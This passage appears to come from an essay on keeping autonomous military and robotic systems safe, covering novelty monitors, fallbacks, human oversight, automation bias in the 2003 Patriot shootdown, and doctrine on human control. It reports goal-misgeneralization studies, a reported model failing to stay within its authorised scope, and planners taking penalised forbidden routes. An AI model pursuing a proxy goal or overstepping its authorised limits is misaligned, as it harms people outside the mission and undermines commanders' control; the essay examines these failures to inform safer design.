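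*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes a robot car built this way. One network estimated from camera images how likely each movement was to cause a collision, and a second, compress-and-rebuild network measured whether the scene was familiar. The car drove 50% faster than a cautious baseline in familiar surroundings and went back to that baseline in unfamiliar ones. While driving cautiously, it collected images so that it could learn the new place and drive faster there later.

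In 2014, the US Air Force began installing an automatic ground collision avoidance system on its F-16s. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. The system's designers ranked avoiding collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, so they made it wait until almost the last moment, when a pilot who was still in control would already have acted. This keeps false alarms rare enough for pilots to leave the system on.

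Waiting until the last moment works for an F-16 because engineers know very accurately how it pulls up. The convoy's fallback is to brake, and how well that works depends on the road. A truck travelling at 15 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, stops in 22.5 metres. A half-second delay before braking adds 7.5 metres, making 30. If the cameras see 40 metres ahead, the truck can stop in time. On mud, where the brakes slow the truck by only 2 metres per second every second, the same stop takes about 64 metres, and the fallback fails although it passed every test on dry ground. To be able to stop within 40 metres, the truck would have to slow to less than 12 metres per second when it reached the mud, before anything had gone wrong.

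A fallback also relies on a model of the world. The ground collision system, for example, can't avoid a mast that someone put up after its map was made. A fallback needs testing in a wider range of conditions than the main system.

### Continue, fall back, abort or ask

The right response to a doubtful alarm depends on how much the response would disrupt the mission. With the monitor above, an alarm has a 28% chance of being real. If slowing down delays the convoy by ten minutes and prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when carrying on in truly unfamiliar conditions would cause an average delay of more than about 36 minutes. If aborting causes an eight-hour delay, that threshold rises to about 29 hours. A sensible system therefore slows down on weak evidence and aborts only on strong evidence. It also has to act while less disruptive responses are still possible, since a convoy halfway across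 a failing bridge can no longer take the long road.

Aborting isn't always safe either, as the withdrawal from Desert One showed. An aircraft that abandons its mission over enemy territory still has to fly home.

Asking a person makes most sense when the person has information the system lacks and there is time to wait for an answer. A truck moving at 15 metres per second covers 450 metres while someone spends 30 seconds looking at its camera feed, so it should slow down or stop in the meantime. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same delay when the slow adviser is a language model. A fast detector flags an odd scene, and the language model then chooses among fallback plans. Until it answers, the robot's controller makes only movements that keep all of those plans possible. This approach would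 also suit a human adviser who answered within the time the controller allowed.

One person can supervise several vehicles as long as they need help at different times. But a dust storm or a new jammer can set off every alarm at once. If 20 trucks each need 30 seconds of attention, the last one waits more than nine minutes.

Jamming can also cut the link the system needs to reach its operator. Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon must stop if it can neither complete its engagement within its limits nor reach its operator. This rule is cautious, but an enemy who learns of it can defeat the weapon just by jamming its link. Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance instead continue after the link fails, towards a target the pilot has already marked. Because the pilot chose the target before the link was lost, the drone needs permission to act alone only for a few hundred metres. Permission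 to search for another target after losing the link would be much broader, and nobody could correct a mistake the drone made while searching.

The enemy can also exploit a monitor. Stripes on a truck may fool the recognition software, but the truck also survives if the stripes set off a novelty alarm and the drone turns back.

### When people trust the machine too much

Handing a decision to a person helps only if the person exercises judgement. In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both people aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and that the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but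 had taught them too little about spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

A person was formally in charge of that decision. Wood and colleagues write that common objections to decision-support software include automation bias (the tendency to accept what a machine recommends) and action bias (a preference for doing something over waiting). The Tornado case fits both. The updated American targeting doctrine of April 2026 also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mail.ru.

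Warnings like this are hard to act on because users get little practice at spotting errors in a tool that is usually right. One remedy would be to plant known errors in the tool's output during exercises and record how many the officers catch. If they catch only four in ten, their approval is weak evidence that the output is correct.

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 report from a Georgetown University research centre, makes related proposals for tools that advise commanders. It recommends continuous testing, in which users share performance figures with data scientists and analysts. Each unit would also have a responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer, who would spread information, report incidents, and record users' mistakes as well as the software's. Recording users' mistakes matters most for overreliance, because if a log records only that the software misidentified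 an aircraft, reviewers cannot tell that several people checked the screen and agreed with it.

Records would also supply the numbers for the alarm calculation, which are otherwise guesses. Staffing is an obstacle. The Pentagon office that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts by February 2026, KJZZ reports. Putting an officer in every unit would take far more people than that.

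### Free to choose the method

It would be useful if software could work under mission command, as a good subordinate does. But its designers would have to supply, through instructions or training, the limits that a lieutenant would know his commander wanted without asking. If they left one out, convoy-planning software that was free to choose a new route when a bridge was down might pick one through a hospital's grounds.

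A learned system may also have learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level, and rewarded it for getting the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin on the way. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training, so the agent had not been taught to prefer one over the other.

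In another of their games, an agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, and the agent learned to collect them as a goal in itself. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them after it had more than it could use. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it learned to do by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent still followed it and kept losing points.

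These were small agents in simple games, and training with the coin in varied places reduces the problem, but the failure still shows what monitors can miss. Everything in the altered level was familiar and the agent moved as well as before, so a distance check or a check for clumsy movement would have detected little. An observer had to know what the coin was for to see that the run had failed.

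The question of scope remains even for far more capable systems. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in September.

Designers can try to limit improvisation by penalizing forbidden actions, but the planner will still choose one if its benefit exceeds the penalty. If a route through hospital grounds saves four hours and carries a penalty equivalent to three, the planner takes it. Removing the route from the list of options works better. The planner may then find no permitted way to arrive on time, and it should report that to the commander instead of relaxing a rule. A ban also works only if the map is accurate. A planner with a strict rule against entering hospital grounds can still choose a route through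 a hospital that its database lists as a warehouse.

A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of banned ones because nobody can foresee every harmful action. But it also blocks useful actions that nobody thought to include. If the list covers only roads and bridges, the planner can't use a ford. A workable compromise is to give the planner more freedom when its actions are easier to undo. It could send a scout to look at the ford, or turn the trucks round, without asking. It would need a person's approval to fire a weapon, cross a border or enter a protected site. This resembles the earlier rule for dead ends, though here the commander would be protecting people outside the convoy as well as the mission.

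Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* warns that battlefield decision support can fragment authority, and that armed forces are adopting it faster than their doctrine, training and oversight can keep up. Congress may set some limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal to require that autonomous weapons let operators supervise and stop them, include a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. Those records can help people find out afterwards whether a system was pursuing its intended goal or a different one it had learned in training, but they don't stop it from pursuing the wrong goal at the time.

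American doctrine may be moving the other way. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against such weapons, says that a January 2026 Pentagon memo "apparently" dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The April targeting doctrine is more explicit. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

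The two arrangements differ most when the person is busy or the radio is dead. Nothing happens then if a human has to start each action, but the action goes ahead if the software starts it and a human may only intervene.
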